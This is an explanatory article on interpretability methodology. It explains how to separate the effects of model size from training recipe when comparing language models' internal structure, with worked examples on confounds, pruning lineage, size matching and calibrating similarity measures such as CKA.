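# Separating model size from training recipe when comparing the internal structure of language models

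## Why size and training recipe are mixed together in released models

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network transforms the list at each position separately. The lists that the layers output are the model's activations, and they differ from text to text. The model computes them using its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every text. A model's size, or parameter count, is the number of its weights.

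Developers usually quote size as a single figure, which doesn't show how the parameters are distributed or how many are used per token. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), embeddings take up 302 million of about one billion parameters in the family's smallest model, but only about 5% of the parameters in the 27-billion-parameter (27B) model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, so they need separate counts for total and active parameters. One model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 26 billion parameters in total and activates 3.8 billion per token. Extra parameters can also add width, depth or both. In Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, so the larger one is wider but no deeper, while the 32B model has 64 layers.

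A model's internal structure is the way its activations or weights are organised, as opposed to the text it produces. To compare models, researchers reduce some aspect of that organisation to a structural measure, a number or class that they can compute for each model. For example, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured the share of attention that each attention head gives to the immediately preceding token, averaged over the tokens of a sentence. He then followed the highest-scoring head through training in four sizes of one family of research models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size. In the larger models, this "1-back" attention appeared earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. Because all four sizes learned from the same data, this comparison shows the effect of size about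 as directly as possible, which comparisons between released models seldom do.

### What else changes when size changes

A training recipe is everything the developer chose besides size: the data, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the number of training tokens, architecture options, optimiser settings, and any distillation or post-training. Distillation trains a model to imitate the output probabilities of another, usually larger, model. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. A family is a group of models that one developer releases under one name, with a broadly shared recipe.

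Suppose somebody finds a structure in Qwen3 32B but not in Gemma 3 1B, and attributes the difference to the 32-fold gap in parameters. The models also differ in training data, with about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen and 2 trillion for Gemma. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,669 entries and Gemma's has roughly 262,000, so the two models split the same sentence into different tokens. Gemma also learned from a teacher model's probabilities during pretraining. Any of these differences could affect the structure, and comparing one pair of models can't show which of them does. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same problem in studying data with off-the-shelf models, which "vary simultaneously in data, optimizer, and modeling decisions".

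Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but more remain than the shared name suggests. Google DeepMind trained the 1B Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. The smallest model was therefore trained on a seventh as many tokens as the largest, but nearly four times as many per parameter. It also lacks the image encoder that the other three have. In Gemma 4, the 12B model takes in raw image patches and audio without the separate encoders that the other sizes use, and the two smallest models arrange their embeddings differently.

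*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made its 14B model by pruning layers and dimensions from a 24B parent and retraining what was left by distillation. Mistral then pruned the 8B model from an early version of the 14B, and the 3B from an early version of the 8B. The 3B model has fewer layers than the 14B (26 versus 40), but it has also gone through three rounds of pruning instead of one. Size and training history change together in this family, so comparing its models with each other cannot separate the effects of the two.

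Post-training adds another difference between small and large models. Qwen Team post-trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from larger ones, but put the flagship models through four stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is a reason to compare base models where the developer has released them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of an added architectural component across 64 models trained from scratch, measured base models because a difference found after post-training might come from the post-training itself. At each size, the models compared also had the same tokens, data order, random seed, tokenizer, depth and width, so that a difference could be attributed to the component. Tuning can also affect results. The study's ordinary 8B transformer, once tuned, scored 2.5 points above another laboratory's baseline with the same data and budget.

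Outsiders often cannot list all the differences between two models' training recipes. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes "open-recipe" releases, which include code, configurations and either the data or a way to rebuild it, from "open-weight" releases, which include the weights and enough information to run them. It classes Qwen, Gemma and Llama as open-weight. Part of the recipe is therefore unknown for the most studied model families, and outside researchers cannot adjust for it.

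There is decent evidence that differences in these ingredients matter. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open base models. Adding details of architecture and data to parameter count and token count improved the predictions by a relative 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark. Benchmark scores measure outputs, though, and two models with similar outputs may still differ inside. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes closer to measuring internal structure. It examines 61 models, trained to have known behavioural quirks using seven training methods and two base architectures, with four techniques that look inside the network. It reports that how well the techniques worked differed greatly depending on the training method, the data mix and the base model, even among models that showed their quirk equally often.

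### Splitting a measurement into parts

A short formula, the standard one for experiments that vary two factors at once, helps to keep track of what a comparison can show. For a structural measure S,

S = mean + size effect + recipe effect + interaction + noise.

The mean is the average over all the models compared. The size effect is how far models of a given size depart from that mean, averaged over recipes, and the recipe effect is how far models with a given recipe depart from it, averaged over sizes. The interaction is the difference between the result for a particular pairing of size and recipe and the sum of the mean and these two effects. It is present whenever the effect of size depends on the recipe or, equivalently, the effect of the recipe depends on size. Noise is the variation between training runs that differ only in random seed, plus measurement error.

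Subtracting one model's value from another's cancels the terms they share. For a small and a large model under recipe A,

S(large, A) − S(small, A) = [size(large) − size(small)] + [interaction(large, A) − interaction(small, A)] + noise.

The mean and the recipe effect cancel in the difference, but the interaction remains. The difference is therefore the effect of size *under recipe A*, and it carries over to recipe B only if the interaction is small. The other comparisons work the same way.

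| Comparison | Terms that cancel | Terms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Small against large, same recipe | Mean, recipe effect | Size effect, interaction, noise |
| Recipe A against recipe B, same size | Mean, size effect | Recipe effect, interaction, noise |
| Small model of A against large model of B | Mean | Size effect, recipe effect, interaction, noise |
| Size gap under A minus size gap under B | Mean, size effect, recipe effect | Interaction, noise |

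The third row is the Gemma and Qwen comparison above. The last row isolates the interaction, and it needs four models.

Interactions are easy to find when people look for them. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, a preprint from JPMorgan Chase, Sengupta (2026) switched five ingredients on and off in different combinations in a model with about 51.5 million active parameters. One ingredient, a gate on the attention output, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 nats (the unit of that error) when added alone to the plain model, in a single run. Averaged over 16 combinations with the other ingredients and over two seeds, it changed the error by +0.0018 nats, which is within the noise. The study measured prediction error and varied only parts of a recipe, so it gives no estimate for size and structure, but it does make it unsafe to assume that effects simply add.

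When models differ in size, keeping the recipe the same can mean fixing either the total number of training tokens or the number of tokens per parameter. The models in Trott's study all trained on about 300 billion tokens, or over 20,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 730 for the largest. Magnusson and colleagues instead used 100 tokens per parameter at every size, so their larger models trained on more text. Both approaches are sensible, but they measure slightly different effects of size.

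### An invented grid

This example uses invented numbers. The measure runs from 0 to 1. Two model families, A and B, each have a small and a large model, and the sizes match across families.

| Invented values of S | Recipe A | Recipe B | Effect of recipe (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Large model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Effect of size (large − small) | 0.40 | 0.07 | |

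A researcher who studied only family A would report that size adds 0.40 and that the structure belongs to large models, while one who studied only family B would report that size adds 0.07 and hardly matters. Each would be right about the family they studied. The two size effects differ by 0.33, so their average of 0.235 is not accurate for either recipe.

A researcher who has only the small A model and the large B model sees a gap of 0.42 but cannot tell how much of it is due to size. If we change size first and then recipe, size accounts for 0.40 and recipe for 0.02. If we change recipe first, recipe accounts for 0.35 and size for 0.07. Size therefore explains either 95% or 17% of the gap, depending on the order, and the data give no reason to prefer one order. When the interaction is this large, there is no single correct way to divide the gap, so it is more useful to report the whole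 grid.

The interaction remains when the measure is converted to log-odds, where size adds 1.69 under A and 0.33 under B. The original measure stops at 1, which leaves family B little room to rise and could by itself produce an interaction. Log-odds stretch out the ends of the range, and a change of scale like this can remove some interactions.

Real models have shown a similar kind of pattern, though in behaviour rather than structure. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a preprint from a small company, gave models a list of pairings between entities and tasks and asked for one of them back. They measured the number of pairings at which recall falls halfway from its single-pairing level to chance. This number was essentially flat across five Pythia models from 410M to 12B, at 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4. Across Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B,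 it was 3, 10, 24 and 16, where 24 was the most the test could register. The two families are level near half a billion parameters but far apart near three billion, so the recipe gap opens at the larger size, which is the reverse of the invented grid.

The paper calls this a recipe-associated contrast "rather than an identified causal interaction", since the families differ in many ways at once. Its second analysis, of finer recall curves for 11 models of at most 3B parameters, instead found a clear association with size and no detectable one with recipe. I would not rely on the null result for recipe, because only three of the 11 models had a modern recipe. Also, a regression with one term for size and one for recipe assumes the same slope for size under both recipes, so it could not show an interaction even if there were one.

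### What a small peer can and cannot settle

A full grid is often not possible because it requires two families with matching sizes and a measure that works in all four models. A simpler check needs only one more model, a size-matched peer that has about the same parameter count as the small model in question but a different recipe. The conclusions this check can support depend on the result.

If the peer has the structure, that one counterexample refutes the claim that models this small cannot have it, provided that the measure captures the same thing in both models and the value is well outside the noise. In the invented grid, the small B model scores 0.65, so small models do not have to stay near 0.30. Size still adds 0.40 under recipe A, so this result does not show that size is irrelevant, nor does it identify which of B's ingredients made the difference.

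The counterexample is also limited if developers pruned the peer from a larger model, as with the 3B model in Ministral 3, because the peer may have inherited the structure. Finding the structure there would show that 3 billion parameters can hold it, but not whether a model of that size can learn it from scratch.

If the peer also lacks the structure, a researcher can conclude much less. Size may be the reason, but the two models' recipes may also share the cause, such as too little code in the data or too short a training run, or the measure may miss a form that the structure takes in small models. Finding more peers without the structure makes the size explanation more likely only to the extent that their recipes differ in ingredients that could matter, so five small models trained on similar web data provide little more evidence than one. Even a varied set covers only the recipes that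 somebody has tried. To show that size is the cause, a researcher has to change size while holding the recipe fixed and see the structure appear. That finding still applies only to that recipe until someone repeats it with another.

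## Choosing the models: size ladders, size-matched peers and controlled suites

To separate size from recipe, researchers need models trained for that purpose, or released models that come close. A size ladder is a set of models from one family that vary in size. Size-matched peers have different recipes but similar parameter counts. A controlled suite is a set of models trained for research so that only stated factors vary, sometimes including both size and recipe. In every case, researchers need open weights to compute structural measures and disclosed parameter counts to match models by size.

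### Suites built for the comparison

Pythia is a controlled suite of models from EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and then again on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, with the same data order across sizes and the same batch size. The suite also includes 154 checkpoints of each model's weights, saved during training.

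Learning rate and depth still vary across the models. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the two largest. Depth doesn't rise steadily with size, since the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1.0B model has 16. A measure that depends on depth could therefore dip between these two sizes mainly because of the drop in layers. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 of each, so these pairs are better for testing width alone.

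A fixed recipe may also suit some sizes better than others. Biderman and colleagues ran attention and the feed-forward network in parallel at every size, although developers generally advise against this below 6B parameters. They also used batches four to eight times the usual size for models under 1B. Their small models still scored about as well as same-sized models from OPT, an older Meta family. This suggests that the choices did little harm to performance, but they may still affect internal structure differently at different sizes.

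Pythia's two corpora allow a limited test of the effect of training data. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it make about one and a half passes, while the standard models make less than one pass through their 334 billion tokens. A difference between the final models could therefore come from removing duplicates or from repeating data in the second pass. Comparing checkpoints from before the 207-billion-token mark rules out the repeated pass as a cause.

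DataDecide varies the data much more widely. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. One corpus is Dolma 1.7, a large open text collection, and others are the same collection without code, without Reddit, or without both mathematics and code. Three more mix Dolma with filtered web text in different proportions. A researcher who suspects that a structure depends on code can compare models trained with and without code at all 14 sizes, and so directly estimate the interaction between code and model size.

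The suite stops at 1B, however, so it can't be used to test a claim about a structure that appears at 7B. It also has three full runs only for the 1B models. At smaller sizes, runs with the second and third seeds stop after 25% of the target compute budget.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, built a smaller suite around OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They retrained it from scratch on 210 billion tokens with ten experimental changes, which together affected 1.8% of the tokens. They also trained 179M, 546M and 2.7B models with the same changes. Only the 1.5B model has an unmodified counterpart, the original OLMo-2-1B, so the suite can't show whether the effect of the changes depends on size. Any structural difference between the two 1.5B models also couldn't be attributed to a particular change without separating the effects of all ten. The two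 1.5B runs follow the same learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 steps, after which the retrained model's rate falls to zero, so earlier checkpoints give the fairest comparison.

Researchers can also compare model families that share a corpus. Pythia, EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo, and sets of RWKV and Mamba models were all trained on the Pile. RWKV and Mamba carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Comparing these families holds the corpus roughly fixed, but the architecture, optimiser and token budget can vary. If a structure appears in both a Pythia and a Mamba model of the same size, attention isn't necessary for it. If it appears only in the Pythia model, attention is one of several possible explanations.

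### Why a commercial ladder is seldom a clean contrast

Qwen, Llama and Gemma cover larger sizes and more recent recipes than the research suites, so most researchers will want to include them. Before using one of these ladders to study the effect of size, researchers should check the developer's documentation for how the small models were made.

The small Llama models are a clear case of inheritance. According to Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single pass, then distilled them from the 8B and 70B models. NVIDIA's copy of the model card lists a budget of up to 9 trillion tokens. Mistral's 3B model, as described earlier, went through three rounds of a similar process.

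Other developers also make smaller models by pruning larger ones. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8B model pruned from a 31B one. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 8B to 4B and Mistral NeMo 12B to 8B. They made two versions of the 4B model, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers, so the two have the same parent and nominal size but different shapes.

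A pruned 3B model may contain structure learned at 8B because pruning keeps some of the parent's trained weights. Suppose an 8B model has learned to copy a name from earlier in the text, using two attention heads in different layers. Pruning methods are designed to remove the parts that matter least, for example the layers whose removal raises prediction error least, so a useful pair of heads has a good chance of surviving. Retraining then starts with the pair in place, while a 3B model trained from scratch would have to form it from random weights. Pruning can also destroy a structure by removing one of the heads, so its absence from a pruned model is hard to interpret too.

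There is good evidence that a pruned model's weights remain recognisable after further training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the unit that behaves most like it in the other, then measures how similar the paired units are. The test traced each layer of the pruned models Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to a particular layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can use it when a developer doesn't say where a small model came from. It won't detect distillation alone, because a model trained from random weights on another model's outputs counts as independent.

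Performance is a poor guide to how much a model has inherited. In the preprint *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half and retrained it on 50 billion more. When pruning removed whole layers, the pruned model's average benchmark accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 60.7% for the same small architecture trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens. Training from scratch on all 250 billion tokens raised the latter figure to 66.2%. However, for two of the four pruning methods that remove whole components, the pruned models kept a small lead over those trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens.

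The lead also shrank with heavier pruning and nearly vanished when about 81% of the parameters were removed. Llama 3.2 1B has roughly 85% fewer parameters than its parent, yet Zhu and colleagues could still trace its layers. The pruning methods and token budgets differ, but it seems that a small model can lose most of its performance lead while its weights can still be traced to its parent.

Even when models can be told apart by their weights, a particular structural measure may not differ between them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a preprint, registered in advance the hypothesis that its 14 models shared a geometric arrangement because they shared lineage. It then added two models trained from scratch without a teacher, OLMo-2-1B, which ranked seventh, and TinyLlama-1.1B, which ranked fifth. Both ranked above the two pruned Llama models, and this result doesn't support the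 hypothesis. TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 1B have the same general architecture and similar sizes, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) scored 0.831 on each.

The preprint concludes that distillation had no measurable effect on this property. This negative result is useful, but the two models also differ in training data, which could have had an opposite effect that cancelled out the effect of distillation. The result also covers only one property, so a researcher studying another would need to repeat the check.

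Qwen3's base models are a cleaner size ladder. Qwen Team trained every size in the same pretraining stages: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion tokens with more science and code, and then long documents. Using the base models avoids the distillation that smaller sizes go through in post-training. Gemma 3's base models are already distilled, because its distillation happens during pretraining. Qwen3's pretraining data include text generated by earlier Qwen models, but this is true for every size. The learning rate, batch size and model shape vary across sizes.

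One ladder with these problems is weak evidence, but several can help. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested how well 27 quantised models, whose weights are stored at reduced precision to save memory, could still define rare words. Across families, damage was strongly related to parameter count, but they noted that this comparison mixes size with family, so they repeated it within six families whose members share a tokenizer. The larger model was less damaged in five of the six.

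This is the right kind of check, but at least five out of six would happen about 11% of the time by coin toss, and the study measured behaviour rather than internal structure. It also found that quantised builds of the same model from two providers gave different results, so a structural comparison should use the developer's original weights and record exactly which file was measured.

### Equal tokens or tokens that grow with size

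The two ways of setting a token budget, a fixed total or a fixed number of tokens per parameter, lead to very different training runs. Pythia's fixed total gives about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model. DataDecide's fixed ratio gives 100 billion tokens for the 1B models and 400 million for the 4M models. Qwen3 also uses a fixed total, but a much larger one, with about 60,000 tokens per parameter at 0.6B and 1,100 at 32B. Gemma 3 falls between the two approaches because its budget grows more slowly than model size.

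Either choice can produce a misleading size effect. If a structure forms once a model of any size has trained on 20 billion tokens, every Pythia model would have it. No DataDecide model below 200M parameters trains on that many tokens, so in that suite the structure would seem to need 200M parameters. If a structure instead needs 50 training tokens per parameter, every DataDecide model would have it. In Pythia, it would be present up to 2.8B parameters and missing at 6.9B and 12B, so it would seem to disappear because the models are larger.

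With intermediate checkpoints, a researcher can compare the models in a ladder both at equal training tokens and at equal tokens per parameter. Pythia's checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart for most of training, so a researcher can compare the finished 12B model with the 1.4B model after 35 billion tokens and the 410M model after about 10 billion, when all three have had 25 tokens per parameter. The match isn't perfect, because the smaller models are still early in their learning-rate schedules while the 12B model has finished its schedule. Magnusson and colleagues left intermediate checkpoints out of part of their scaling analysis for this reason. A size effect is still more convincing if it appears in both comparisons than if it appears in only one.

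### Rules for matching sizes

Released models rarely have exactly the same parameter count, so the researcher needs to define how close in size two models must be to count as peers. The researcher should fix this tolerance before computing the measure, since otherwise it is easy to keep only the peers that give the expected answer. A ratio is more sensible than a difference, because 500 million parameters is a large gap for a 1B model and a trivial one for a 30B model.

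The size ladder can help set how closely peers must match in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure rises by 0.10 each time size doubles, and that peers may differ in size by a factor of up to 1.25. The size mismatch could then account for a gap of 0.10 × log₂(1.25), or about 0.03. A gap of 0.04 between peers would therefore be weak evidence of a recipe effect, while the mismatch would be unlikely to explain a gap of 0.30. This assumes that the slope is similar under both recipes, which may not hold if size and recipe interact, so a closer match is still better.

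Size comparisons need to include or exclude embeddings consistently, especially for small models. Biderman and colleagues list GPT-Neo 125M as equivalent to Pythia 160M because the two have the same number of parameters outside the embeddings. Their advertised sizes differ by a factor of 1.28, so the pair would fail a tolerance of 1.25 on total parameters. Counting embeddings also changes the size of the steps in a ladder. From Pythia 70M to 160M, the total grows 2.3-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 4.5-fold, from 18.9 million to 85.1 million.

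Biderman and colleagues recommend the parameter count without embeddings for most analyses. That makes sense for measures taken inside the layers, but reporting the count with embeddings as well takes almost no extra work. Qwen3 models up to 4B use one embedding table for both input and output, while those from 8B upward have two, so total counts aren't fully comparable between the smaller and larger models. Model names can also be inaccurate, so they shouldn't replace either count. OLMo-2-1B, for example, has 1.5 billion parameters.

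A mixture-of-experts model can have different peers depending on whether size means total or active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, so its peer is Qwen3 32B by total count and a 3B model by active count. Qwen Team reports that its mixture-of-experts models can perform about as well as dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) with a fifth of the active parameters. By that estimate, Qwen3-30B-A3B would perform like a dense model of about 15B, which matches neither count. The safest course is to leave such models out of the main comparison, then check whether adding them changes the result.

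### How the counting rule changes the comparison

For example, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one. They tested 19 models that take both images and text, from four families, and left out closed models because their sizes are unknown. They compared each pair of models within a family on 222 categories of question. A category counted as inverse scaling if the smaller model beat the larger on at least five more questions than it lost.

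The table shows the results under different rules for which pairs to include. The pair counts, and the rates for dense models and for similar image encoders, follow from the study's list of models.

| Pairs included | Model pairs | Cases | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs within a family | 47 | 375 | 3.6% |
| Larger model has at least twice the total parameters | 44 | 326 | 3.3% |
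| Larger model has at least twice the active parameters | 37 | 239 | 2.9% |
| Dense models only | 25 | 193 | 3.5% |
| Both models have a similar image encoder | 27 | 271 | 4.5% |
| Smallest against largest, in three families | 3 | 9 | 1.4% |

Applying the active-parameter rule to all pairs removes ten of them, which is 21% of the pairs but 36% of the cases. In seven of the ten, the model with more total parameters has fewer active ones, so it was questionable to call it the larger model. The pair Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B and 32B, by contrast, fails the total-parameter rule because the two models have nearly equal totals, but it easily passes the active-parameter rule.

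Image encoders also complicate the count. In the InternVL3.5 family, the encoder grows about twentyfold between the 14B and 38B models, so part of the added size is outside the language model. Some inverse scaling remains under every rule in the table, so the general finding is fairly robust, but the frequency of inverse scaling ranges from 1.4% to 4.5% depending on the rule. The study measured accuracy, but researchers comparing the internal structure of the same models would face the same choices, and should make them before looking at the results.

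### Which set can answer which question

Seeds in this table means complete training runs for each combination of size and corpus.

| Set | Sizes | Corpora | Seeds | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | The Pile, with and without duplicates | 1 (PolyPythias adds more at small sizes) | Does the measure change with size when the data and token budget stay the same? |
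| DataDecide | 14, from 4M to 1B | 25 | 3 at 1B, 1 below | Does the effect of size depend on the corpus? |
| Families trained on the Pile | Matches near 0.15B, 1.4B and 2.8B | 1 | Usually 1 | Does the structure appear under a different architecture? |
| OLMo-2 models retrained by Bordt and Pawelczyk | 4, from 179M to 2.7B | 1, with ten changes | 1 | Do the changes, taken together, alter the structure at 1.5B? |
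| Qwen3 base models | 6 dense, from 0.6B to 32B | 1, unpublished | 1 | Does a trend from the research suites continue in larger, more recent models? |
| Gemma 3 base models | 4, from 1B to 27B | Unpublished, with budgets that vary by size | 1 | Does a similar trend appear when every size learns from a teacher? |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 3 | Unpublished | 1 | Does a structure found at 8B survive pruning and retraining? |

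## Making a structural measure comparable across widths and depths

A structural measure can change with size even when a model's organisation stays the same. Larger models usually have wider layers, so a token's activations form a longer list of numbers, and some similarity scores rise with the length of the list. Larger models also have more layers and attention heads, so a score defined as the highest in the model is chosen from more candidates. Tokenizers also differ between model families. Trott's 1-back measure records attention to the preceding token, which might be a whole word in one model and half a word in another. The size and recipe effects in the formula for S include these artefacts, and a researcher who doesn't correct for them may mistake them for structure.

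### Similarity measures and a small example

Two models of different widths have no neurons that correspond one to one, so similarity measures compare how each model arranges the same inputs. Suppose a researcher runs n texts through both models and takes one list of activations per text from a chosen layer. These lists form the rows of two matrices, X and Y, which have n rows each but can have different numbers of columns. After the researcher subtracts the mean from each column, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

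CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is high when pairs of texts with large inner products in one model also have large ones in the other. Rotating either set of activations, or rescaling it uniformly, leaves CKA unchanged.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from distances. For each model, the researcher computes a dissimilarity D between every pair of texts, often one minus the correlation between their activations. Then

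RSA(A, B) = Spearman correlation between D_A(i, j) and D_B(i, j) over all pairs i < j.

Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so RSA is high when both models put the pairs in a similar order from closest to farthest.

Nearest-neighbour measures ignore distant pairs. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) takes the k texts closest to each text in each model and averages the share that the two models have in common:

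mKNN(A, B) = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of text i's k nearest neighbours in model A.

All three measures are computed from a pair of models. To get a value of S for each model in a size ladder, a researcher can compare every model with the same fixed reference model.

Here is an invented example with four sentences and two models that each have a single dimension.

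| Sentence | Position in model A | Position in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, about rain | −3 | −2 |
| 2, about rain | −2 | −3 |
| 3, about tax | 2 | 3 |
| 4, about tax | 3 | 2 |

Both columns already have a mean of zero. XᵀY is 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, and XᵀX and YᵀY are both 26, so CKA is 24² / 26², or 0.85. For RSA, the distances between sentences 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 are 1, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 1 in model A, and 1, 5, 4, 6, 5 and 1 in model B. The Spearman correlation between these lists is 0.45. In both models, each sentence's nearest neighbour is the other sentence on the same topic, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1.

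The same two models therefore score 0.85, 0.45 or 1, depending on the measure. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score. One baseline is the average over all 24 ways to assign model B's four positions to the four sentences, which is 0.33 for both CKA and mKNN and 0 for RSA. Eight of the 24 assignments give a CKA of at least 0.85, so in this example a CKA that looks high is no evidence that the models are similar.

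### Chance similarity and effective dimension

CKA's chance level falls with more inputs and rises with more dimensions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for unrelated activations with equal, uncorrelated variance in every dimension, it is roughly proportional to width divided by the number of inputs. The average chance score for mKNN is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors and n is the number of inputs, so it doesn't depend on width.

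Real activations don't have equal variance in every dimension, and a more exact formula takes this into account. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a preprint, give the average CKA over all shuffles of one model's inputs as

average chance CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal components (the uncorrelated directions that account for most of the variance). Ten equal variances give a PR of 10, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. In the four-sentence example both PRs are 1, and the formula for chance CKA gives 1/3, as before. With 1,024 inputs and a PR of 100 in both models, chance CKA is about 0.10, and it rises to 0.14 if one model's PR doubles. Adding neurons without spreading the variance over more directions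 doesn't change chance CKA.

The inflation also occurs when models really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two sets of activations have a true CKA of 0.25, for example, the value computed from a fixed number of inputs still approaches 1 as width grows.

One remedy is an unbiased version of CKA, which leaves out each text's inner product with itself and corrects for the finite sample. Shi and colleagues show that its average over shuffles is zero regardless of the effective dimension, with a typical deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

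Gröger and colleagues propose a more general remedy, calibration against a permutation null, which works for any similarity measure. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each text in one model has a random partner in the other, and recomputes the score. Doing this 200 times gives 200 chance scores. The threshold τ is roughly the 95th percentile of these and the observed score together, and the calibrated score is

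s_cal = max[(s_observed − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0],

where s_max is the highest value the measure can take. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity stays at 1.

### The best layer

Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, because nobody knows in advance where two models will match. With a 12-layer reference, a 24-layer model gives 288 pairs of layers and a 48-layer model gives 576, so the deeper model is more likely to get a high score by chance. When Gröger and colleagues compared unrelated artificial models made of random numbers, the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with 2.

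Calibrating each pair of layers and then taking the maximum still left the score somewhat inflated. Gröger and colleagues fixed this by calibrating the maximum itself. For each shuffle, they reordered the inputs in the same way in every layer of one model, recomputed all the scores and kept the highest. They set the threshold from these shuffled maxima. This tests whether the best match beats chance, but a trend in the calibrated score with model size is harder to interpret.

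### The dispute over convergence

These corrections matter for a well-known claim about size. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). They tested this on 1,024 image-caption pairs by giving the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measuring how similarly the two kinds of model arranged the pairs.

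Gröger and colleagues repeated this with 204 pairs of vision and language models, taking the best pair of layers each time. Calibration reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mKNN with ten neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are near which, but that there is little evidence their global geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

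A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, and Gröger and colleagues describe their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not as proof that it doesn't happen. The trend also mixes the effects of size and recipe, because they rank models from three families by performance.

Shi and colleagues instead looked at size trends within families. They compared each language model with the same 17 vision models and defined the trend as the Spearman correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

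| Family and sizes | Best layer, raw | Best layer, calibrated | Middle layer, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1, 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibrating the best-layer score removed, reversed or greatly weakened the trend in three of the four families, which fits the Aristotelian account. At a fixed depth, though, the calibrated trend was positive in all four.

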